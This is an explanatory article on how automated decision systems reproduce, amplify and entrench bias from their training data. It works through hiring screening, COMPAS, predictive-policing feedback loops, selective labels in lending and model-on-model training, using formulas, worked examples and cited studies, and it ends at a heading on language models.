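# How autonomous AI systems reinforce bias in their training data, and the ethical and legal consequences

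## What it means for an AI system to reinforce bias

An artificial intelligence (AI) system reinforces bias when it learns from records in which some groups unfairly fared worse than others, and its own decisions then repeat, widen or prolong the difference. Employers use AI systems to screen job applicants, lenders to score borrowers, welfare agencies to flag claims for investigation, and police forces to choose where to patrol. These systems learn patterns from training data, which consists of records or text, much of it a by-product of people's earlier decisions.

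Bias here means a systematic disadvantage to a group, usually one that shares a protected characteristic (a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination). Concern about bias in software is older than today's AI. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted the biases of computer systems in 1996 into those that come from social institutions, those caused by technical limits and those that emerge in use.

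### From past records to new decisions

Suppose an employer has kept ten years of job applications. Each record contains features, which are facts about the applicant such as qualifications and earlier jobs, and a label, which is the outcome the developer wants to predict. Here the label is whether a manager hired the person. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes the usual next steps. The developer splits the records into a training set and a test set. During training, the software adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The developer then checks the model's predictions against the test records, which were not used in training. The model gives each new applicant a score, such as a 70% chance that a manager would have hired them, and someone picks the cut-off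 above which applicants go forward.

No one checks at any step whether the managers were right. The test records come from the same managers as the training records, so a model that has learned their prejudices will pass the test, and will score higher because of them. Language models, which produce text, learn in much the same way. They learn to predict the next word, and everyone whose writing is in the training data takes the place of the managers.

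### When nobody reviews the ranking

Here, an autonomous system is software whose output decides or sorts cases without a person judging each one afresh. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, took evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions. The employers had volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding is a poor guide to how common the practice is in the wider economy.

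A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green and gives the hiring manager the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice reads the green candidates' answers and rejects the red candidates after a glance. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. They would have counted as human decisions if the manager had gone through every candidate's answers and CV and weighed the tool's recommendation against them. So among applicants for the same job, low scorers can get an automated decision while others get a human one.

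Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a hiring tool falls within the city's law if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule people's conclusions. The rule rightly covers tools that only screen CVs at an early stage, because most people drop out at that stage. Fortune (2026) reported that a recommendation from the hiring tool Pymetrics only gets an applicant into the pool that a human reviews. Human review therefore does not help applicants whom the tool keeps out of that pool.

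### How the records come to be biased

Sometimes training data accurately describes an unfair world, which Suresh and Guttag call historical bias. The usual example is a recruiting tool that Amazon trained on ten years of mostly male hiring and later abandoned. Suresh and Guttag give a less obvious example. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched the facts, but better data cannot settle whether the results should match them.

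Representation bias arises when the data contain too few examples of some group. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs used to train image software, came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Software trained on it did worse at recognising bridegrooms in photographs from Pakistan or India. The same shortage can produce large errors in face classification. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, cite the best-known result, in which commercial classifiers misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A proportional sample does not always help, because a group that makes up 5% of the population still supplies only 5% of the examples.

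Measurement bias occurs when a label is a proxy for what developers want to measure, and is less accurate for some groups. For example, developers use arrest records to measure crime, but where police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, the same offence is more likely to end in an arrest. Similarly, a model trained on hospital bills to find the sickest patients by predicting spending will underestimate how sick people are if they received less care for the same illness. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that the usual tests miss this bias because they check only whether the model predicts the label.

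Bias from different sources needs different remedies. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector fails too often on women. She fixes it by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that learned from human ratings of job candidates and gives women low scores. He collects more records of women, but this doesn't help because the new records contain ratings from the same raters.

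A dataset can have more than one kind of bias, and the kinds can be hard to tell apart. A file of hiring decisions accurately records whom the managers hired but is a bad measure of who would have done the job well, so it can have both historical and measurement bias. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that gaps in a sample can also create spurious links between a protected characteristic and other traits, and that these look much like the links left by past discrimination. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists the slogan "bias in, bias out" among the field's myths, since developers' choices matter as well as the data. For instance, training that counts every error equally will favour accuracy on the majority.

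### Reproducing, amplifying, entrenching

An AI system can reproduce the bias in its training data or amplify it. Suppose a hiring model is trained on records in which managers hired 50% of the men who applied and 40% of the women. If the model selects similar applicants at the same rates, it reproduces the bias. If it selects 50% of the men and 25% of the women, it amplifies the bias, because the gap grows from 10 percentage points in the training data to 25 in the model's outputs.

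Entrenchment happens over time through a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data that it later trains on or consults. Suresh and Guttag give the example of factory workers who are watched unusually closely. Supervisors see more of their mistakes, so the group's recorded error rate rises, which justifies watching them even more closely. A less visible loop occurs in lending. Lenders learn whether a borrower repays only if they approve the loan, a problem known as selective labels, so when a model wrongly refuses a group, the lender never sees the repayments that would correct the model. A loop can also form without retraining. Darapaneni and colleagues describe an agent, meaning a language model that acts over several steps with tools or memory, that infers once that a person is "likely low income" and carries the guess into every later interaction.

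Each effect needs its own evidence. An audit that finds a system rejecting more women than men shows a disparity. To show that the system reproduces a bias from its training data, an investigator must also know that the data contained that bias. To show amplification, the investigator must apply the same measure to the training data and the outputs, and must compare similar people, because this year's applicants may differ from those in the training data. Outsiders seldom have a commercial product's training data, and a claim of amplification based only on outputs deserves suspicion.

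Showing that a system entrenches bias requires observing outcomes over time, preferably in comparison with a place or period without the system, because a gap between groups can persist for reasons unrelated to software. It also requires a measure that the system does not influence. For example, more arrests in a district cannot confirm a forecast of crime there if police patrolled the district because of the forecast. A feedback loop can widen a gap, hold steady one that would otherwise have closed, or narrow one.

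### Measuring the gap

The invented figures below describe a screening tool and two groups of applicants. "Qualified" means that the person really could do the job.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 25 |
| Selected | 50 | 35 |
| Qualified but rejected | 10 | 5 |
| Unqualified but selected | 10 | 15 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 35% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.70 |
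| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group, which for Group B is 35/50, or 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), US federal agencies generally take a ratio below 0.8, such as Group B's, as evidence of adverse impact.

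The tool's error rates, however, are the same for both groups. The false negative rate, the share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects, is 20% (10 of 50 in group A and 5 of 25 in group B). The false positive rate, the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects, is also 20% (10 of 50 and 15 of 75). The tool still fails the four-fifths rule because fewer applicants in group B are qualified. Whether that justifies the tool's results depends on why fewer are qualified and how well "qualified" was measured.

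There is a further snag. Among those selected, 80% of group A are qualified (40 of 50) but only 57% of group B (20 of 35). No amount of tuning makes all of these figures agree. Darapaneni and colleagues set out the identity behind this, which Chouldechova published in 2017:

FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the share of the group that is truly qualified, and PPV is the share of selected people who are truly qualified. If p differs between two groups, FPR, FNR and PPV cannot all be the same for both unless the model makes no mistakes.

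This arithmetic underlies a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A false positive here is a high-risk label given to someone who does not reoffend, and it is the error that harms the defendant. ProPublica examined 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that similar proportions of Black and white defendants with the high-risk label went on to reoffend, which was also true.

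In practice, the choice of measure often depends on what data is available. An employer can compute selection rates from its own log, but to compute error rates it needs to know how the applicants it rejected would have performed, which it rarely does. Error rates are also misleading if the label is flawed. Re-arrest, for example, depends partly on policing, so a system with equal error rates across groups at predicting re-arrest may still have unequal error rates at predicting reoffending.

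Impact ratios can miss disparities within broad groups, and they are unreliable for small ones. New York's worked example of an audit shows both weaknesses. Women do nearly as well as men in it, with a ratio of 0.979, and no racial group falls below 0.84. When the table crosses sex with race, only Native American and Alaska Native women miss the four-fifths mark, at 0.789. That figure rests on 7 selections out of 17 applicants, and one more selection would have raised it to about 0.90. Under the EEOC guidelines, large gaps may not count as adverse impact where the numbers are small, and smaller gaps may count where they are statistically and practically significant. Pooled figures can also mislead. A researcher who found extensive bias in one vendor's hiring system told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that the vendor's aggregated audits had shown no measurable bias.

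The federal rule may not last, because a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. New York City's impact ratio would still apply because it is set out in the city's own rules.

### Why deleting the protected characteristic is not enough

Removing race or sex from the data does not fix bias, because the remaining data can contain proxies, which are permitted pieces of data that carry information about a protected characteristic. Computer scientists call this approach fairness through unawareness, and Stanford's course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* calls it the "folk theory" of the subject. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north of a city. If a lender's model has no column for group but approves everyone in the north and nobody else, it approves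 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

Removing the postcode as well may not solve the problem, because colleges and home towns on a CV can also reveal which group someone belongs to. Teaching material from MIT OpenCourseWare calls this redundant encoding. Darapaneni and colleagues describe it for caste in India, where a model that isn't given surnames learns the same information from postcodes. With language models there may be no column to delete, since they can make racist associations from a writer's dialect when nobody has mentioned race. Deleting the record of who belongs to which group also prevents anyone from calculating an impact ratio directly.

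Deleting a protected characteristic from a model's data addresses what American law calls disparate treatment, but not disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, and is close to what European lawyers call direct discrimination. Disparate impact, which is close to indirect discrimination in Europe, occurs when a neutral practice burdens a protected group without adequate justification. A model can produce it without any protected characteristic in its data if the data contains proxies for one.

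## What theory shows about amplification and feedback loops

Training a model only for accuracy can make it exaggerate the imbalances in its training data. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, illustrate this with photographs of women who work in healthcare. Some are doctors and some are nurses, but the pictures don't show which. Suppose people have labelled 70% of the pictures "nurse" and 30% "doctor". A model that always answers "nurse" is right 70% of the time. A model that answers "nurse" for a random 70% of the pictures and "doctor" for the rest is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). No strategy does better than 70%, so training for accuracy leads to the model that always answers "nurse". Its outputs are 100% nurses, while the less accurate model keeps the 70/30 split.

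The same can happen in hiring. Suppose managers hired 60% of the men who applied and 40% of the women, and the records contain nothing else that helps to predict their decisions. A model that picks the more likely outcome for each applicant selects every man and no women, so the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 100. If the managers had hired 40% of the men and 30% of the women, the same model would reject everyone and the gap would disappear. The gap would return if the employer ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired. Every man would score 40% and every woman 30%, so an employer working down the list would reach no women until it had gone through all the men.

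This amplification depends on the model being uncertain. If the CVs let it predict each decision almost perfectly, its likeliest answers match the labels and the gap stays as it was. Real records usually fall in between, so a jump to 100/0 is an extreme case. Choosing in proportion is a poor remedy for an employer because it decides between identical applicants by lottery and preserves whatever bias the managers had.

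### Where the extra gap comes from

*BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies software that marks school science tests. Its measure of amplification, BiasAmp, is the gap between two groups in the model's outputs minus the gap between them in the labels. The measure works equally well for hiring.

Take a model that has learned from managers' decisions. The share of a group that the model selects equals the share that the managers selected, plus the false positives (applicants whom only the model selects), minus the false negatives (applicants whom only the managers selected). Both are shares of the whole group here, unlike the usual error rates, which are shares of the unqualified and of the qualified. Subtracting group B's figures from group A's gives:

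BiasAmp = (FP_A − FP_B) + (FN_B − FN_A)

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by managers | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| False positives | +6% | +2% | |
| False negatives | −2% | −6% | |
| Selected by the model | 54% | 36% | 18 points |

In this invented case, BiasAmp is 8 points, and the formula gives the same result, (6 − 2) + (6 − 2) = 8. The managers' impact ratio of 0.80 just satisfied the four-fifths rule, but the model's ratio of 0.67 does not. The model agrees with the managers on 92% of the applicants in each group, so a developer who compared only accuracy between the groups would find nothing wrong.

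A model can amplify the gap between two groups only if its error rates differ between them. If both groups have the same false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR), the gap in the outputs equals the gap in the labels multiplied by (1 − FPR − FNR), so a model that makes some errors but beats guessing shrinks the gap. For example, with both error rates at 20%, a 25-point gap in the labels becomes a 15-point gap in the outputs.

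Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's errors can favour one group because training averages errors over all the examples. In their data, high-scoring answers by students still learning English made up less than 1% of all answers, so they had less than 1% of the influence on the model. The model learned what a good answer looks like almost entirely from other students, and may mark down a good answer with unfamiliar phrasing.

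The formula holds for any model, but this explanation describes only a tendency. A small group loses little if the same features indicate a good answer in every group. BiasAmp treats the labels as the standard, so it is zero for a model that exactly reproduces prejudiced managers' decisions. Errors can also cancel out. If the model wrongly rejects 10% of group B and wrongly selects another 10%, the group's selection rate does not change, although a fifth of its members got a result that differs from their label.

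### One model for two groups

A model can treat two groups unequally even when its training data contains equal numbers of each. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) proves results about ridge regression, a method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. Its definition of bias amplification compares prediction errors, whereas BiasAmp compares selection rates. The "observed difficulty disparity" is the difference in average squared error between two groups when one model serves both, and the "expected difficulty disparity" is the difference when each group has its own model. Amplification occurs when the observed disparity is larger than the expected one.

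A case with a single feature shows how this can happen. Suppose an employer predicts job performance from a test, and two equally large groups have the same average score. Each extra point on the test goes with 1 extra unit of performance in group A and 2 in group B, and the scores have a variance of 4 in group A and 1 in group B. With enough data, separate models would fit both groups exactly, with no gap in error. A shared model has to use one slope for everyone. The best-fitting slope is 1.2, close to group A's, because more widely spread scores have more influence on the line. The average squared error is then 0.16 for group A and 0.64 for group B.

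Subramonian and colleagues derive formulas for models with many features, which add two factors a developer can control, model size and training time. They examined training time with three features for every four training examples. Models with more adjustable parameters than examples generally amplified the disparity, and smaller ones generally reduced it. After very short training, the disparity was about the same as separate models would have produced. Longer training mostly increased the amplification in large models and the reduction in small ones. A developer may therefore be able to limit amplification by stopping training early.

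Training one model on two groups can also help the group with worse data. In one experiment, researchers randomly coloured images of handwritten digits red or green, then deliberately mislabelled 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. Models trained separately on each colour differed widely in accuracy. A model trained on both recognised red and green digits about equally well, because the cleaner red examples also improved its recognition of green digits.

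The theory assumes roughly bell-shaped data with no missing values, and it uses a linear model to represent a neural network. Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that amplification may work differently in nonlinear networks, which include nearly all modern ones. Applying the formulas also requires good estimates of how features and label errors vary within each group, which are hardest to get for small minorities. The theory is most useful for explaining why amplification can appear or disappear depending on design choices, and laboratory tests are needed to measure how much of it real models produce.

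### The Oakland simulation

The effects described so far occur in a single round of training. The best-known work on repeated rounds began with a simulation of Oakland, California, which Kristian Lum and William Isaac described in *To predict and serve?* (2016), reposted by the AI Incident Database. They ran an algorithm published by PredPol, which sold crime forecasts to police forces, on Oakland's records of drug crime. The algorithm treats crimes rather like earthquakes, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the forecast for its grid square.

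Lum and Isaac recorded which squares the algorithm flagged on each day of 2011. They also used a national health survey and a synthetic population of Oakland to estimate where drug users lived. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them. The algorithm would have directed patrols at Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents.

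So far, the simulation shows a model reproducing bias. To create a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime in any square they targeted, and fed the extra crimes into the next days' forecasts. The gap in predicted crime rates between targeted squares and the rest then kept growing.

No officer acted on these forecasts, and as The Markup (2021) noted, the study used none of PredPol's actual predictions. The company objected that it does not forecast drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, answered that a PredPol lobbyist had told the San Francisco police in emails that the company's predictions included drug crimes.

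Other critics said the map of drug users may be wrong because people do not always take drugs at home. The researchers' organisation, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the incidents were for possession, and that the feedback result does not depend on the map. That is correct, but the result does depend on the 20% figure, which nobody had measured.

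### Patrols drawn from an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, replaced the simulation with a model simple enough for proofs. One officer covers two areas, here called Northside and Southside, and the aim is to give each area the same share of patrols as it has of crime. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Every day someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the urn gains a ball of that colour.

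Suppose first that crime is equally common in both areas. The patrols should be split 50/50, but they settle at a random split whose probabilities depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. If the old records show 600 crimes in Northside and 400 in Southside, the split will very probably stay within a few points of 60/40 indefinitely. The officer finds more crime in Northside because he goes there more often, so the new records show a similar disparity to the old ones.

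Now suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in Northside and an 11% chance in Southside. Northside's fair share of patrols is 10/21, or 47.6%, but Ensign and colleagues prove that its actual share goes to zero.

The reason is easiest to see if patrols follow only the latest batch of records. If 1,000 patrols are split evenly, the 500 in Northside find about 50 crimes and the 500 in Southside find about 55. Northside then has 47.6% of the new records, which matches its share of crime. But if it gets 47.6% of the next patrols, it will supply only 45.2% of the next batch, because the same difference in crime has counted twice. The difference counts again in every round, and after 24 rounds Northside gets about 9% of the patrols.

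The proof establishes the end point but not how long the urn takes to reach it. If the urn never loses a ball, each new record changes the mixture less than the last. Ignoring random variation, such an urn needs tens of billions of times as many records as it held at the start to go from an even split to ten Southside patrols for every Northside one. So a force that trains on decades of records could stay near its historical split, while one that trains on recent months could drift quickly.

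Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with estimates for Oakland's two busiest areas, removing each ball with a probability of 1% per round to imitate PredPol's limited training window. The busiest area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share rose towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

### Adding residents' reports

Police records also contain crimes that residents report, and those can enter the data wherever the officer happens to be. Let w_d be the weight of discovered crime in the data and w_r the weight of reported crime, with w_d + w_r = 1. Let d and r be the rates at which an area produces discovered and reported crime, with N for Northside and S for Southside. Northside's long-run share of patrols is:

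x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λ*κ]

where λ* = r_N / (r_N + r_S) and κ = w_r(r_N + r_S) / [w_d(d_S − d_N)].

If both kinds of record reflect true crime, λ* is Northside's fair share, 47.6%. κ is large when reported crime dominates the data and small when discovered crime does. With equal weights, κ = 0.105/0.005 = 21, and Northside gets 11 − √(121 − 10), or about 46.4% of the patrols. With a weight of 0.95 on discovered crime, κ falls to about 1.1 and Northside gets about 29%. The table gives these and other results from the same formula, including a case in which Southside has twice as much crime.

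| Weight of discovered crime | Northside's share, crime rates 10% and 11% | Northside's share, crime rates 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fair share) | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 46.4% | 26.8% |
| 0.95 | 29.0% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Total runaway therefore occurs only when all the data comes from patrols. When reports carry half the weight and the areas have similar crime rates, the loop lowers Northside's figure by about one percentage point. The distortion is larger where crime rates differ more, and Ensign and colleagues stress that those are the places where a forecast would be useful. The distortion also depends on the offence, since victims report many burglaries, while officers themselves usually find the drug possession they record.

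### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues also found a way to break the loop without changing the forecasting software. When the officer discovers a crime, someone draws another ball and adds the new record only if the two balls differ in colour. A record from Northside is therefore added with a probability equal to Southside's share of the balls, and a record from Southside with a probability equal to Northside's share.

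Suppose crime is equally common in both areas but Northside gets 90% of the patrols. If the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime each day, 1,000 days of patrols will turn up about 90 crimes in Northside and 10 in Southside. The rule keeps 10% of the Northside records and 90% of the Southside ones, which leaves about 9 of each. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled.

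Residents' reports do not need this filter because patrols do not produce them. In simulations of a year with PredPol's algorithm, the uncorrected forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right shares. The corrected forecasts fluctuated around the right shares but remained noisy.

The correction removes only the effect of where patrols go. If officers in Northside record offences that their colleagues in Southside let pass, the filtered data will still show more crime in Northside. The police must also know which records came from patrols and be willing to discard most of the records from their busiest areas.

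### Testing the assumptions about policing

Ensign and colleagues assume that reports and discoveries both track true crime, but they concede that this assumption, one of their most important, is doubtful. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites findings from Kensington, where police were more likely to hear about and accept complaints from middle-class residents and tended to reject reports from white working-class residents. People in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crime. If a district reports only half as much of its crime as its neighbour does, using reports to assign patrols will stop a feedback loop but send too few patrols to that district.

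Policing may also affect how often people report crime, so reports can be part of the loop too. Isaac cites research in which a 10% increase in police officers per head was associated with a 1.54% rise in the reporting rate for household thefts, which would strengthen a loop. He also cites a Milwaukee study that found a net loss of 22,200 emergency calls from minority neighbourhoods after police officers beat Frank Jude. Such a drop weakens the loop, but in an undesirable way, by lowering recorded crime where people distrust the police.

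The urn model also holds crime rates fixed. If patrols deter crime, discoveries in a heavily patrolled area should fall and some officers should move elsewhere, which would partly correct the loop. Estimating how far this happens requires empirical data.

Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) relaxed some of these assumptions in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* by using recorded crimes from Baltimore. They simulated 300 days of policing with PredPol's algorithm and with hot-spot policing, the older practice of sending officers where crimes have clustered. Both methods produced feedback loops. Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol's algorithm was the most accurate method in 87.5% of scenarios and gave the most equal average police shares to Black and white neighbourhoods in 62.5%. But inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew in every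 scenario under PredPol, and in only 75% and 37.5% of scenarios under the two versions of hot-spot policing. A longer simulation might therefore have reversed the ranking.

The direction of the bias depended on the data. With records of aggravated assault, PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods, and with records of all crimes they drifted towards white ones in most scenarios. The racial gap narrowed in some runs, but only when patrols had started concentrated on one group's neighbourhoods and were drifting towards the other's. Such a gap can close and then reopen in the other direction. Semsar and colleagues also suggest that a seasonal shift in reported crime can temporarily pull patrols away from an established hot spot.

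These results suggest that feedback loops do not always harm the group that past policing harmed, and that ordinary policing can also create loops, contrary to two common claims. However, the results come from simulations that assume how likely an officer is to detect a crime or a resident is to report one, so they cannot replace audits of police systems in real use.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

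Lending and hiring have a different kind of loop, caused by missing records rather than extra ones. The records are missing because of selective labels, which means that the decision about a person determines whether the outcome is observed. Courts have this problem too, since they see whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge released the defendant. The missing records affect both the training and the testing of a model. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that when lenders test a credit model on approved applicants, the results systematically misrepresent its accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

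Suppose a lender approves any group whose estimated repayment rate is at least 80%. In one small group, 90% of people would repay, but the lender has made only 20 loans to its members, and by bad luck only 15 borrowers repaid. The estimate is 75%, so the lender stops lending to the group. The lender then gets no new repayment data, so the estimate stays at 75% however often it retrains its model.

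If the lender instead overestimates a group's repayment rate, it makes the loans, sees the defaults and lowers its estimate. Under selective labels, therefore, only underestimates persist. Small groups are at greater risk because a misleadingly low repayment rate is more likely in a small sample. With 20 past loans and a true repayment rate of 90%, the chance of an estimate below 80% is about 4%. With 200 loans, it is less than 1 in 10,000. The lender can make this error without prejudice, simply by following its data.

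Real lenders score individuals on many features, so what they learn from other applicants can partly make up for the missing repayment data on those they reject, provided that repayment depends on the same features in every group. A lender can also approve some applicants just below the cut-off to see whether they repay, though this leads to some extra defaults.

In hiring, the size of the problem depends on the label. An employer has job performance labels only for the people it hired. If the label is instead a manager's decision to hire, the employer at first has one for every applicant. Once it adopts a screening tool, it has no such label for anyone the tool rejects before a manager sees them.

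An obvious repair, retraining a model on the people it accepted, can fail. In one example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), every model within a certain range accepts the same type of applicant, and all of those applicants succeed. The new data then contain only successes of that type and no information about anyone else.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that naive solutions do not guarantee fairness over time. They split the true fairness measure into a part the lender can observe and an error from predicting the missing labels, then train a decision-making system that accounts for both. It did about as well as a system that could see every true label, but only in partly artificial test environments, where the researchers had the labels that a real lender lacks.

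### Models trained on the output of models

A model can also directly produce training data for its successor. People use software to tag photographs or write text and post the results online, where developers collect them to train the next version. Taori and Hashimoto worked out when this process stays stable. In their setup, each round adds m new examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model, and the developer retrains on everything collected so far.

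Their condition for stability is that the training method is "consistently calibrated". This means that the bias in a model's outputs differs on average by no more than a small amount, δ, from the bias in its training data, whatever the labels in those data happen to be. A method that samples in proportion can meet this condition, while one that picks the likeliest answer may not. If δ does not grow as the data grow, the outputs never drift further from the original human data, on average, than:

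(m + k)/m × δ

Suppose δ is 1 percentage point. If models label half of the new examples, the bias can drift by at most 2 points, and if they label 80%, by at most 5. Each generation carries over part of the previous one's error and adds its own, but new human labels dilute the total. Without any human labels (m = 0), there is no limit on the drift.

The experiments included a stable case and an unstable one. In the stable case, an image classifier was trained on data in which half the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share of dogs in its predictions had risen by only 0.8 points. The unstable case used photographs of activities in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model labelled 90% of them as women, an error of 20 points. The theoretical limit, five times the initial error, was therefore 100 points, too high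 to constrain the bias. Within 16 rounds, the share labelled as women reached 97%. For activities in which most of the people were men, the model labelled a growing share as men.

The way a language model chooses its words also affects amplification. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. The average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per text over 13 rounds when the model sampled its words, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the likeliest text. The second increase exceeded the theoretical limit because the calibration condition did not hold. Drift need not make every measure worse, as the share of toxic text fell by about 3 points when the model searched for the likeliest text.

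Stability here means staying close to the original human data, including any bias in them. The limit also assumes that people keep producing examples the model has not influenced, which becomes less realistic as more people write and label with AI.

A small group can also disappear from the training data by chance, even when each model samples in exact proportion to the data it learned from. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the data and a model generates 100 examples for its successor. There is a 13% chance that none of them will come from the group, and a successor trained only on those examples could not learn about it. The group would then be permanently lost in that run, even though its average share across many possible runs stays at 2%.

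In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of image classifiers, each learning from labels supplied by the one before it. Over 40 generations, accuracy on two sets of coloured digits fell by 10 to 15%, and unfairness between the colour groups grew. They also trained chains of image generators, and with a collection of celebrity faces, the minority group eventually disappeared from the output. It was hard to predict which group and label would come to dominate. For the celebrity faces, the label that took over was not the one that had been more common in the original data.

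Mixing in an equal amount of real data greatly slowed the decline, as Taori and Hashimoto's formula suggests it would. Wyllie and colleagues also tried choosing each training batch so that groups and labels were more evenly represented. This reduced unfairness on most of the datasets, but not on one where the generator had produced too few faces from most racial groups for sampling to correct the imbalance.

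Developers could easily overlook such a decline. When Wyllie and colleagues tested each classifier against labels from its predecessor, it appeared almost 100% accurate and almost perfectly fair, because both models made the same mistakes. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models retrained repeatedly on synthetic biographies. Gaps between demographic groups widened while perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, improved. To catch the decline, developers need to measure these gaps in each generation, on data that no earlier model produced or labelled.

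## Experiments on single models

In experiments, researchers control what goes into a model and record what comes out, so they can measure effects that theory only predicts. Early experiments used photographs. In 2017, Jieyu Zhao and colleagues found that software for labelling activities in pictures associated some activities with men or women more strongly than its training data did. Because the pictures came from existing collections, it was hard to tell what caused the exaggeration.

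In *Bias Amplification in Image Classification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues planted artificial biases in a simple image-sorting task. How strongly a model amplified these biases varied with its accuracy, its capacity (roughly, its size) and the amount of training data, and changed a great deal during training. Amplification appeared mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the category the model had to predict. Hiring may well meet this condition, since a first name usually reveals an applicant's sex, while nothing on a CV clearly shows how well they would do the job. However, the experiment used artificial images and did not test hiring, so this is a guess.

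### Prompts and settings that change the bias

Some of the bias amplification reported in image generators came from the way researchers measured it. Preethi Seshadri and colleagues compared pictures from Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, with the captioned pictures it was trained on. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the generator seemed to exaggerate gender stereotypes, but that much of the excess disappeared once Seshadri's team accounted for differences between the training captions and the test prompts. The captions were detailed, while the prompts were short and did not mention gender.

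Suppose a collection has 100 pictures of engineers, 30 of them women, and the captions for 20 of the women say "female engineer". The captions that say only "engineer" then describe 10 women and 70 men. A generator that produces 12.5% women for the prompt "engineer" has reproduced the proportion in those captions, even though women make up 30% of the engineers in the collection. In the real comparison, some amplification remained after the correction.

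Roos and colleagues also warn against using employment statistics as the baseline, because even a generator that faithfully copied a stereotyped collection would differ from those statistics.

In their own experiments, Roos and colleagues changed the bias of finished models without retraining them. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. The user can set the number of steps and the guidance strength, which controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. In one test, they trained a model on handwritten digits, 90% of which had a background colour that matched the digit. The share of generated digits with the matching colour was below 90% with weak guidance and few steps, and above 90% with strong guidance.

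For the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of women in Stable Diffusion's pictures fell from 5.1% to 1.3% as the number of steps rose. The pictures soon stopped improving on a measure of quality, but the share of women kept falling. A company that changes a setting to get faster generation or sharper pictures can therefore change its generator's bias unintentionally, and a measurement of a model's bias is hard to interpret without knowing the settings used.

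Developers cannot yet choose the outcome in advance either. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) imagine a developer who wants a generator to show women in each profession at the rate in official statistics. Matching that rate in the training data is not enough, and no existing training method reliably produces the chosen rate.

### Exaggerated and new biases in language models

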